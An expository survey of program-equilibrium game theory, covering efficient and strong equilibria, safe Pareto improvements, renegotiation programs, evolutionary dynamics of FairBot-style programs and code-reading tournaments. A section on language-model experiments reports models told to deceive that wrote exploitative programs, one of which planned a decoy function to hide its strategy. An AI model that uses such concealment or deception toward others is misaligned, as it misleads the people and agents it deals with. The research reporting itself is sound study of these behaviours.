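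In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an outcome is efficient exactly when at least one player always cooperates. If neither does, both could cooperate slightly more often, and each would gain three times as much from the other's extra cooperation as it lost from its own. The efficient equilibria therefore range from payoffs of about 3.67 and 1, through 3 each, to 1 and about 3.67. In the Harm game, they range from 4 and 0 to 0 and 4, because the threat of Harm can make a player accept 0.

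Nash equilibrium gives no reason to follow this rule, since two players who submit DefectBot can reach mutual cooperation only if both change programs. The rule makes most sense for players who can talk before they submit their programs. If they can agree on any pair of programs, they have no reason to choose a pair when another is better for both of them.

### Deviations by groups

*Strong equilibrium* requires that no group of players, including the group of all players, can make every member better off by changing their programs together. With two players, a strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium where no other outcome is better for both.

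With three players, requiring a strong equilibrium can rule out the fairest outcome. In the pirates game, copy-checking programs can protect the even split of 10 each against any lone deviator. But if pirates 1 and 2 both submit DefectBot, they get 14 each, and pirate 3 cannot stop them because a single lawyer has no effect. The even split is therefore not a strong equilibrium.

Three DefectBots do form a strong equilibrium. Pirates 1 and 2 already get 14, the most that anyone can get, so neither would join a deviation. Pirate 3 gets nothing no matter what it does alone. The outcome is also Pareto-efficient, despite the wasted gold, because pirate 3 can gain only if one of the others loses.

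Many ordinary games have no strong equilibrium. *Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) therefore adds a mediator that acts for the players who authorise it and can respond to the absence of the others, but cannot force anyone to use it. *Mediators and Truthful Voting* (Peleg and Procaccia, 2020) distinguishes mediators that know only which players have refused their services from mediators that also know what those players will do. A program that reads its opponents' code resembles the second kind.

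Even a well-informed mediator cannot always protect a minority. In one of Peleg and Procaccia's examples, five voters choose among four options, and the option with the most votes wins. Option a wins with two votes because the other three voters, who all rank it last, each vote for a different option. If one voter deviates, the other four can elect that voter's least favourite option. But if the three all vote for option b, it wins however the other two vote.

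### Choosing the best consistent outcome

Garrabrant (2017), in *Cooperative Oracles*, uses efficiency to settle what two given programs do, not which programs the players should submit. Suppose each program in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates with exactly the probability with which the other cooperates. If both cooperate with probability x, each player averages

3x + (1 − x) = 1 + 2x.

Every x from 0 to 1 is consistent with both programs. The ε-grounded FairBot avoids this ambiguity by sometimes cooperating without checking what its opponent does. Garrabrant's programs instead consult a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that reports how likely any program is to output a given action, even if that program consults the same oracle. More than one set of answers can be correct, so more than one reflective oracle exists. A *cooperative oracle* is one whose answers lead to an efficient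 outcome, here x = 1.

The oracle can choose only among outcomes that are consistent with the programs, so two DefectBots still defect. Mutual defection is also the only consistent outcome if one program matches its opponent's probability of cooperating and the other aims for 0.01 less than its opponent's. Because of this small attempt at exploitation, both players lose everything they could have gained from cooperating.

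A third player can also make the rule useless. If the game includes a jailer who makes no choices and whose payoff is minus the sum of the two prisoners' payoffs, the jailer's payoff falls from −2 to −6 as x rises from 0 to 1. No change helps the prisoners without hurting the jailer, so every x is efficient. The simple selection rule has the same problem in any game with bystanders who have a stake in the outcome, such as the miner who loses fees when blockchain users cooperate.

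Garrabrant's answer is to count only the players who matter to the interaction. Say that player i depends on player j if i's program or payoff refers to what j does, either directly or through a chain of other players. A change is a *stratified Pareto improvement* for player i if

1. player i gets more;
2. every player on whom i depends gets at least as much as before;
3. nothing changes for players who do not depend on i.

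The jailer depends on the prisoners, but they do not depend on the jailer, so the jailer's loss no longer blocks the prisoners' mutual cooperation. The third condition keeps the oracle from improving the outcome of one game at the expense of players in an unrelated one.

A commenter on the proposal objected that dependence should be a matter of degree. Suppose the jailer must choose one prisoner to receive an extra payoff of 10⁻¹⁰. Both prisoners' payoffs now depend on the jailer, so every outcome is efficient again, even though the extra payoff is negligible. Garrabrant calls the notion of dependence "clunky" and thinks a better one is hard to find. Another commenter suggested asking whether any group could make its members better off whatever everyone else did. Under that test the jailer would make no difference, but the pirates' even split would fail.

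A shared oracle also helps players who only need to coordinate. If two programs accept both A and B but list them in different orders, the oracle can give both programs the same answer. But if A favours one player and B the other, the choice of oracle decides who gets the better deal. Garrabrant wants each player to specify what it considers fair and leaves open how a player should decide that.

### Efficient deals that clash

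Suppose player 1 submits a copy-checking program for the bargain in which it cooperates 60 per cent of the time, while player 2 submits one for mutual cooperation. Each program belongs to an efficient equilibrium, but their texts differ, so each punishes the other. Both players get 1 if the programs punish with Defect, and −4, the worst outcome in the game, if they punish with Harm. As *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* points out, playing one's part in an equilibrium can end very badly if the other player has a different equilibrium in mind.

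Talking beforehand does not always help players reach a deal. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, note that players judge a deal by what they expect to happen without it. In Chicken, a driver who expects the other to swerve gains nothing from agreeing to toss a coin over who swerves. Even a driver who does not expect this has a reason to claim to expect it.

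*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) drops the assumption that the players know each other's programs. Each player instead assigns probabilities to the programs the other might submit, and these beliefs may be wrong. A *subjective equilibrium* is a program and a set of beliefs for each player, where the program maximises the player's expected payoff given that player's beliefs.

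Their main example is the Scheduling Game, in which two players each choose one of three time slots and meet only if they choose the same one. Meeting in Slot 1 gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and player 2 a payoff of 1. Slot 2 reverses these payoffs, and Slot 3 gives both players a payoff of 1. If the players do not meet, both get nothing.

Suppose player 1 thinks player 2 will submit either a yielding program, with probability c, or "always Slot 2". The yielding program chooses Slot 1 if it reads the exact text "always Slot 1" and otherwise chooses Slot 2. If player 1 submits "always Slot 1", its expected payoff is 3c. With any other text it gets at most 1, because player 2 is then certain to choose Slot 2. Player 1 should therefore submit the stubborn program "always Slot 1" if c is above 1/3. If player 2 has the corresponding beliefs, both submit stubborn programs and get nothing, even though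 each program was the best choice given its player's mistaken beliefs.

Without further assumptions, subjective equilibrium rules out no program in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because for any given program, a player may be certain that the opponent will cooperate only with that exact text. Useful conclusions therefore require restrictions on what players believe.

### Changes that help whatever the players expected

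Players who disagree about what will happen may still agree on a change that leaves both at least as well off in every case. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced this idea for games that people send representatives to play, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). For example, two countries on the verge of war over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the territory as the war would, without the destruction.

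In a program game, a *safe Pareto improvement* is a rule for replacing programs. If both players follow the rule, neither gets less than with their original programs, whatever those were, and for some original programs at least one player gets more.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld construct such improvements by changing the game's payoffs while keeping its strategic structure. In their version of Chicken, each player gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0. Player 2 would never choose this on its own, because swerving always gives it more.

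Suppose the players can commit to joint plans and payments. They can then replace every ordinary payoff v with 0.5v + 2.5. For instance, if player 1 dares and player 2 swerves in the new game, the plan has player 2 concede and player 1 pay it 3 of the 8, leaving them with 5 and 3. If both dare, the plan randomises between a crash and both swerving, so they each average −2 instead of −9.

The formula does not change either player's preference between daring and swerving, whatever the player expects the other to do. Both should therefore expect the new game to go as the old one would have, and no outcome is worse for either of them than before. They have to make the commitment together, but they do not have to agree on who would have swerved. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies similar reasoning to someone who chooses a game for others to play.

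DiGiovanni and colleagues avoid the joint commitment by putting the improvement inside each program. A *renegotiation program* contains a default program, which is what the player would otherwise have submitted, and a renegotiation function, which replaces some outcomes with others that are at least as good for both players. It works as follows:

1. Check whether the opponent's program is also a renegotiation program. If it is not, run the default program against it.
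2. If it is, work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. Apply both players' renegotiation functions to that outcome. If the results match, play this player's part in the new outcome.
4. If the results differ, play the default action.

If both players in the Scheduling Game have stubborn defaults and both functions replace a clash with Slot 3, each player gets 1 instead of 0. If player 2's default yields, the defaults already agree on Slot 1, so player 1 still gets 3.

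DiGiovanni and colleagues show that adding renegotiation never lowers a player's expected payoff if the player is certain that nobody will punish the addition. This means that any opponent that does not end up renegotiating must respond to the new program as it would to the default alone. The yielding program above fails this condition. It yields only to the exact text "always Slot 1", so if player 1 adds a renegotiation function, the yielding program chooses Slot 2 and player 1 gets 0 instead of 3. The condition is a limited form of the requirement to treat like behaviour alike, and copy-checking programs violate it.

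### The Pareto meet minimum

Renegotiation can also fail because of incompatible demands. Suppose player 1's function replaces a clash with a coin toss between Slots 1 and 2, worth 2 to each player on average, while player 2's function replaces it with Slot 3. The results differ, so both players return to their incompatible defaults and get nothing.

DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program accept a set of outcomes. If the two programs' sets overlap, a selection function that both programs share picks an outcome that is efficient within the overlap. The players have to agree on this function, but they have little reason to disagree about it, because a player who dislikes it can change which outcomes its program accepts.

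How much a player can safely accept depends on the *Pareto meet minimum*, the lowest payoff that player gets at any efficient outcome. The efficient outcomes of the Scheduling Game are Slot 1, Slot 2 and lotteries between them, so the Pareto meet minimum is 1 for each player.

After a clash, player 1 can accept any outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and itself at least 1. These outcomes are Slot 3, Slot 1 and the lotteries between them. Player 2 can accept any outcome that gives player 1 exactly 1 and itself at least 1. Slot 3 is the only outcome both can accept, so each player gets 1. Player 1 gives up little by accepting Slot 3, because player 2 gets no more from Slot 3 than from giving in to player 1's demand for Slot 1.

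In general, let m₁ and m₂ be the payoffs in the Pareto meet minimum, and let u₁ and u₂ be the payoffs that the programs would otherwise reach. Player 1 adds the outcomes at which

player 1 gets at least max(m₁, u₁) and player 2 gets exactly max(m₂, u₂).

Player 2 does the same with the roles exchanged. If both do this, and they can use lotteries to produce the necessary payoffs, their sets share an outcome that gives each player the larger of its two numbers. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player then gets at least its Pareto meet minimum, even though the players have not agreed on a particular deal.

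The additions have to depend on what the opponent's program accepts. Suppose the programs would otherwise agree on an outcome worth 2 to player 1 and 0.8 to player 2. If player 1 always added Slot 3, the selection function might choose it, and player 1 would lose 1. The formula above avoids this by adding only outcomes worth at least 2 to player 1.

No stronger guarantee is possible without further restrictions on beliefs. Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2's program is one of two types. With probability c, it accepts Slot 1 from a program that never accepts the coin toss, but insists on the coin toss if player 1's program would accept it. Otherwise, it accepts only the coin toss or Slot 3 and prefers the coin toss. A program that refuses the coin toss averages

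3c + (1 − c) = 1 + 2c,

while one that accepts it gets 2. Refusing is better if c is above 1/2. If both players think this way, both refuse and end up at Slot 3 with 1 each, although the coin toss would have given them 2. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that the players can remain arbitrarily close to the Pareto meet minimum even if they renegotiate many times and improve the outcome in every round.

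The value of the guarantee depends on the game. In both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Harm game, the Pareto meet minimum is 0 for each player, since one efficient outcome gives player 1 a payoff of 4 and player 2 a payoff of 0, and another reverses these payoffs. The guarantee prevents the clash that gives both players −4 in the Harm game, but it adds nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player can already secure 1 by defecting.

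### When a fallback invites tougher demands

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by DiGiovanni and colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists what its result requires. The players must know each other's payoffs, commit to their programs independently and be able to verify each other's commitments. Each must also believe that adding a fallback will not make the opponent bargain harder.

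A player in the Harm equilibrium has no reason to believe this. It expects to face a copy-checking program that plays Harm against any program whose text differs from its own, so adding a renegotiation function would lower the player's payoff from −1.5 to at most −2. The guarantee therefore does not remove the Harm equilibrium, because it applies only to players who do not expect such a program.

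Even without copy-checking, an opponent may have a good reason to bargain harder. Suppose player 2 in the Scheduling Game thinks that player 1 will give in to a demand for Slot 2 with probability a. If a clash gives both players nothing, demanding Slot 2 averages 3a, while accepting Slot 1 gives 1. Player 2 makes the demand only if a is above 1/3. But if a clash leads to Slot 3, the demand averages

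3a + (1 − a) = 1 + 2a,

which exceeds 1 for any positive a. The fallback makes the demand free of risk, and player 1 may end up with 1 where it would have got 3.

*Update for readers*, a later note on the result, credits Lukas Finnveden with pointing out that the argument against punishment is questionable for this reason. It proposes offering the fallback only to opponents who do not use it to bargain harder, but expresses limited confidence in this fix. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda also says that the algorithm needs reworking, and adds that opponents might react to a crude feature, such as whether a program renegotiates at all, instead of examining the exact terms.

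A player with a fallback has less to fear from a clash and may demand more, so an opponent may also want assurance that it won't. The agenda distinguishes two ways to rule this out. Under *participation independence*, a player demands the same whether or not the opponent takes part in the renegotiation. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it also demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the opponent would not take part. A player who demands 60 per cent from everyone, but would have demanded only 50 per cent with that knowledge, satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence, and makes conflict more likely with opponents who never renegotiate. Researchers have not settled whether opponents should insist on foreknowledge independence.

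### Whether to assume equilibrium at all

DiGiovanni argues in *Taboo "equilibrium"* that Nash equilibrium is the wrong starting point for bargaining between AI systems that can make conditional commitments. In equilibrium, each player's program is a best response to the program the other actually submits. Players could ensure this by learning about each other's programs before submitting their own, but they may have a reason not to.

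Suppose Bob can look at Alice's program before choosing his own, which would let him avoid a conflict. Alice expects anyone who looks to give in, so she can write a program that demands more from anyone who has looked. Bob may then prefer to commit without looking and risk a conflict. He faces the same problem if his program lowers its demands whenever they are incompatible with Alice's, because her program can detect this and demand more.

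One objection is that capable players can learn to predict each other from past behaviour. DiGiovanni replies that past interactions may have involved lower stakes, and that the players may have changed their strategies since. Another objection is that rational players reason alike and can predict each other by introspection. DiGiovanni considers this plausible only within groups of very similar reasoners, since players can share a general theory of rational choice and still differ in how they model a situation or which evidence they notice. The alternative is to treat each player as making a decision under uncertainty and ask which beliefs about the other player are plausible.

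The best reply treats equilibrium as a contract instead of a prediction. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* describes developers who agree in advance on the AI systems that each will deploy. If the agreed systems are in equilibrium, no developer gains by secretly deploying a different one, so the agreement is self-enforcing. This is a good reason to look for efficient equilibria when players can meet before submitting their programs. However, it does not help them choose between efficient agreements that favour different players, and a player who fears having to concede may commit to a program before the meeting.

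Renegotiation programs are useful when such a meeting never happens or ends without agreement, but they still need some shared conventions. Each program has to recognise the other as a renegotiation program, and both have to use the same selection function. If two players who have never communicated wrote equally conciliatory programs in different formats, each program would fail to recognise the other and run its stubborn default.

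## Which programs spread in populations and get written in practice

Each refinement so far is a condition that a rational player's program should meet. Another approach is to model how people or populations come to use programs and see which programs result. This doesn't require anyone to be rational or know what to expect from an opponent, but the result depends on which programs are available at the start.

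### Programs that spread by earning more

The standard model of such a process is *replicator dynamics*. Programs in a large population meet in random pairs, and those that earn more than average become more common. If program i has share xᵢ and average payoff πᵢ, and the whole population averages π̄, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄).

A program that is absent at the start stays absent, so the process can select only from an initial menu.

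Suppose that a share x of the population are CliqueBots and the rest are DefectBots. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a CliqueBot averages 1 + 2x and a DefectBot gets 1, which gives

dx/dt = 2x²(1 − x).

CliqueBots take over from any positive starting share, but they grow slowly while rare because they seldom meet each other. They need about 500 units of time to reach half the population if they start at one in a thousand, and about 500,000 if they start at one in a million. In a finite population, a group that small might well die out by chance first. All of this also holds for FairBots.

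### How unconditional cooperators let defectors in

Among FairBots, CooperateBot earns 3 like everyone else, so replicator dynamics leave its share unchanged. In a finite population, however, its share drifts at random because some programs happen to leave more copies than others. A single CooperateBot among 99 FairBots has a 1 per cent chance of eventually replacing them all if no other program appears.

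If CooperateBots reach a share c, a rare DefectBot gets 4 from them and 1 from the FairBots, an average of 1 + 3c. This is more than 3 once c exceeds 2/3, so DefectBots then start to spread.

As they spread, CooperateBots fall behind FairBots, because a FairBot gets 1 from a DefectBot and a CooperateBot gets 0. DefectBots earn more than FairBots only while there are more than two CooperateBots for every FairBot, so the invasion eventually ends. With f and d for the shares of FairBots and DefectBots, the quantity

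(c + d)/f − 2 ln(c/f)

stays constant throughout, which makes it possible to calculate how far the invasion goes. If a few DefectBots enter a population with 80 per cent CooperateBots and 20 per cent FairBots, they grow to about 18 per cent and then die out, leaving about 45 per cent CooperateBots. If CooperateBots start at 95 per cent, DefectBots reach 89 per cent before the FairBots recover. DefectBots take over for good only if drift has eliminated every FairBot.

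CliqueBots do not have this problem, because they defect against CooperateBots too. As a strict equilibrium, CliqueBot is evolutionarily stable, and FairBot is not.

No program that tolerates rewording can be evolutionarily stable. Let y be a reworded copy of x that acts as x does, and suppose x treats both texts alike. Then x and y get the same payoffs against each other as against themselves, so x never earns more than y, which the definition requires it to do. Evolutionary stability therefore favours brittle programs over robust ones. A weaker condition, *neutral stability*, requires only that newcomers never do better than the incumbents while rare. FairBot meets this condition in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but so do programs that allow CooperateBots to accumulate.

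PrudentBot is a partial solution because it exploits CooperateBots, which keeps them from spreading among PrudentBots. FairBots can still drift in, since both types earn 3 against each other and against their own type. But as long as some PrudentBots remain, CooperateBots earn less than everyone else.

CliqueBot's stability also helps little before one text is established. Suppose a population contains ten differently worded CliqueBots and ten differently worded FairBots, each making up 5 per cent of it. Each CliqueBot cooperates only with its own text and averages a payoff of 1.1. Each FairBot cooperates with all the FairBots, which are half the population, and averages 2, so the FairBots spread.

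Drift can later give CliqueBots another opportunity, since they exploit CooperateBots as DefectBots do but also cooperate with each other. A few CliqueBots with the same text can begin to spread among FairBots and CooperateBots if the CooperateBots' share is above 2/3. The CliqueBots eventually die out if that share is below 3/4 and take over completely if it is above 3/4. After a takeover everyone cooperates again, but the CliqueBots defect against anyone who submits a reworded copy.

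### Eight programs and a thousand starting populations

Duclaux and colleagues simulated replicator dynamics with a menu of eight programs. Their payoffs are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma above with 1 subtracted from each, which does not affect the dynamics. The menu contains CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and four programs that test their opponents by simulation:

- TitForTatBot runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result.
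- DBot runs its opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite.
- OBot cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise, it cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its opponent.

This restricted game has equilibria in which everybody cooperates and others in which everybody defects. It also has an equilibrium in which the players mix CooperateBot, OBot and EBot, and both cooperate in 11 out of 18 encounters. Duclaux and colleagues drew 1,000 starting populations at random, with every mixture of the eight programs equally likely, and all of them ended in full cooperation.

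DupocBot survived in every population, with a final share between 15 and 100 per cent. It survived alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot in 955 populations and alone in 8. These three programs cooperate with each other, so their shares stop changing once the other programs have died out. As calculated above, an equilibrium with only CooperateBots and DupocBots can have at most 2/3 CooperateBots, because above that share DefectBot would earn more than they do. OBot similarly exploits TitForTatBot, and every fully cooperative equilibrium needs at least 1/9 DupocBots to keep DefectBot and OBot out.

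For this menu, the process removes mutual defection, which few of the rationality conditions do. But it does not favour DupocBot over the naive cooperators that depend on it for protection. It also cannot show whether robust programs would beat brittle ones, because the menu contains no copy-checking program.

Duclaux and colleagues repeated the simulations with three other sets of programs. Removing CupodBot made no difference. Adding CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot, which cooperate with everything except CupodBot and DupocBot respectively, reduced the proportion of populations that reached full cooperation to 97.5 per cent. DupocTrollBot cooperates with DefectBot and defects against DupocBot, which can make DupocBot too rare to recover quickly. When they also added one more program and CIMCIC, with which DupocTrollBot cooperates, every population reached full cooperation again.

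Two of the outcomes in the original menu depend on an unsolved problem about proof length. When Duclaux and colleagues assumed the opposite answer, 95.9 per cent of populations reached full cooperation. The rest were still defecting when the simulations ended, because DupocBot was spreading very slowly.

The number of available programs also matters. With eight programs, only about 7 in 1,000 random starting populations contain less than 0.1 per cent DupocBots. With 1,000 programs, the average share would be 0.1 per cent, and a cooperative program could remain for a long time too rare to benefit from its own copies.

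### How much programs need to know

Duclaux and colleagues also varied how much information the programs get about each other. Each program receives a probability distribution over the eight possible opponents, applies its original rule to each one, and cooperates if the total probability of the opponents it would cooperate with is at least α. A higher α makes the program more cautious.

*Transparency* here is the fraction of the uncertainty about an opponent's identity that this information removes on average, from 0 for no information to 1 for certainty. In one version, programs are harder to tell apart the more similarly they behave, and in the other, the more similar their code is. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium.

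| Caution α | Similar behaviour is confusing | Similar code is confusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change from defection to cooperation is abrupt. With α = 0.8 and confusion between similar behaviour, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation becomes possible, and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations almost always ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges of low transparency where they cycled between four programs and both players cooperated about 20 per cent of the time.

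A theorem in the same paper helps explain why cooperation needs information. Suppose each player can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action the player chooses. Then the pure equilibria of the program game give exactly the same outcomes as the pure equilibria of the base game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection, so refinements have no cooperative equilibrium to select.

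The exact thresholds depend on the menu of programs, since adding a program changes both which programs can be confused with one another and whom each program would cooperate with. They also depend on the unsolved proof-length problem. Under the opposite answer to that problem, populations still cooperated at high transparency, but at higher levels of caution, cooperation also appeared at some low levels of transparency, then disappeared and returned as transparency rose.

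### Programs described by continuous parameters

Players can also adjust a program gradually. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, have each player choose a number θ between −5 and 5 instead of writing code. Player 1 then cooperates with probability

σ(θ₁ + γθ₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ),

and player 2 with probability σ(θ₂ + γθ₁). The constant γ, called the coupling, measures how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number. Both players repeatedly change their own number a little in whichever direction raises their own payoff.

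Suppose both currently cooperate equally often. If player 1 raises its number slightly, its probability of cooperating rises by some small amount k, and player 2's rises by γk. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, this costs player 1 k and gains it 3γk, so it pays if γ is above 1/3. For a general game with payoffs R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for exploiting the other player and S for being exploited, Todorov and colleagues derive the threshold

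γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S)

for players who start near a cooperation probability of one half. Their own Prisoner's Dilemma has T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so its threshold is 3/7. In their simulations, players switched from defection to cooperation very close to the predicted value.

However, players can learn to cooperate without reaching a Nash equilibrium. At γ = 0.7, players who start near one half learn to cooperate, but both choosing 5 is not an equilibrium. A player could gain about 1 by dropping to around −4.5, where it would cooperate only 27 per cent of the time while its opponent still cooperated 86 per cent of the time. Players who learn by small adjustments never find this deviation, because a small step down from 5 lowers their payoff.

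At γ = 1.5, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, partly because the menu excludes DefectBot, so a player cannot ignore the other's number and defect. A player who chooses −5 against an opponent at 5 still cooperates 92 per cent of the time, while the opponent cooperates only 8 per cent.

When Todorov and colleagues let the players learn the coupling as well, cooperation depended on the players' initial behaviour. Players who began with a coupling of 1.5 came to cooperate, but those who initially responded to neither number did not reliably do so. The main result therefore shows what happens when players already respond strongly to each other, and gives less reason to expect them to become responsive on their own.

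### Programs written by language models

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write the programs. In their main experiments, two copies of Kimi-K2 submitted Python programs that played ten rounds of a game. Each program could read the opponent's current code and the moves so far. The models then read each other's programs and wrote new ones. Each run had a total of ten submissions, and each pairing had ten runs.

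The two games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and gain a point for every coin they collect. A player loses 2 points whenever the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some models simply to maximise their score, others to do so as cooperatively as possible, and others to use deception where it helped.

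Another language model, GPT-4o, classified the programs. Models given cooperative instructions mostly wrote defences against the opponent's previous program and rarely attempted exploitation. Models given deceptive instructions attempted exploitation most often and wrote nearly all the programs designed to mislead. Models told only to maximise their score mixed defence and exploitation. The deceptive programs did not do much better than their opponents, and all three kinds generally scored highest against cooperative programs.

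In one Coin Game run, a model instructed to be deceptive detected that its opponent followed a fixed rule. It wrote a program that predicted the opponent's reply to each possible move and chose the move with the best immediate result. The model's written plan included a decoy function to hide this strategy, but the program it submitted did not contain one.

Programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first submission and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, and the models settled on variants of tit for tat. With ten rounds, a program can respond to a defection without reading any code, so these results are better evidence about repeated games than about one-shot program games. The models still read each other's programs between submissions, and GPT-4o classified only 9.9 per cent of the new programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one.

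Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then applied replicator dynamics to the three kinds of instruction. In the Coin Game, the models that simply maximised their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population with only cooperative instructions was stable, and so was one with only deceptive instructions, so the starting mixture determined the outcome.

A separate experiment bears more directly on robustness. Pairs of DeepSeek-V3 models independently wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar programs, and each pair played 20 rounds. The programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases that followed mutual cooperation, so they did not need identical texts to cooperate. But the instructions also suggested starting cooperatively and falling back on tit for tat, so it is unclear how much comparing code contributed.

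The models could also predict behaviour from code fairly well. Given 239 strategies written by people, without comments or informative class names, the best model predicted with 88 per cent accuracy whether a strategy would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator for ten rounds. After the researchers scrambled every name in the code, its accuracy was still 84 per cent. That is accurate enough for the threat of playing Defect to deter defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

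### What people enter in tournaments

Public tournaments are weaker evidence, because they have few entrants and reward the highest rank instead of the highest payoff. The forum LessWrong held one for the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in 2013. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, gave the example of a program that cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with a particular CooperateBot. This is essentially TitForTatBot's rule.

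The three highest scorers among the 21 entries ignored their opponents' code and acted at random. This was partly luck, since each pair played only once. When a participant reran the tournament 100 times, the two programs with the highest average scores defected against almost everyone. Three entries always cooperated, which supports Oesterheld's advice to exploit unconditional cooperators in a tournament. The last-place entry found the word "quine" in the code of a program that defected against everybody, and therefore cooperated with it.

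Cooperation had a better chance in a 2014 tournament with 11 entries, where programs played 100 rounds and could simulate each other. The organiser eliminated low scorers in stages. The two joint winners used simulations to check whether their opponent would punish defection, and generally cooperated if it would. In 963 of 1,000 repetitions, the same three programs reached the final and cooperated with each other throughout. DefectBot never survived the first stage. The winners were designed with similar aims to PrudentBot, but they had many rounds in which to punish each other.

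Length limits encourage cruder methods. *Who will win the second installment of the Manifold iterated prisoner's dilemma*, a contest on the prediction-market site Manifold, limited entries to 300 characters of JavaScript, although programs could read and simulate their opponents. A similar contest, *which 240 character program wins*, also gave programs their opponent's entry number, so they could recognise a particular rival without analysing its code.

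Filan entered a Manifold tournament where many entrants cooperated with any program that contained an agreed phrase, although a program that defected could contain the phrase too. Each person could submit up to three programs, and Filan realised afterwards that the best plan was to write two that cooperated only with the third and defected against everyone else. The third would have had an advantage over rivals without helpers, however well those rivals were designed.
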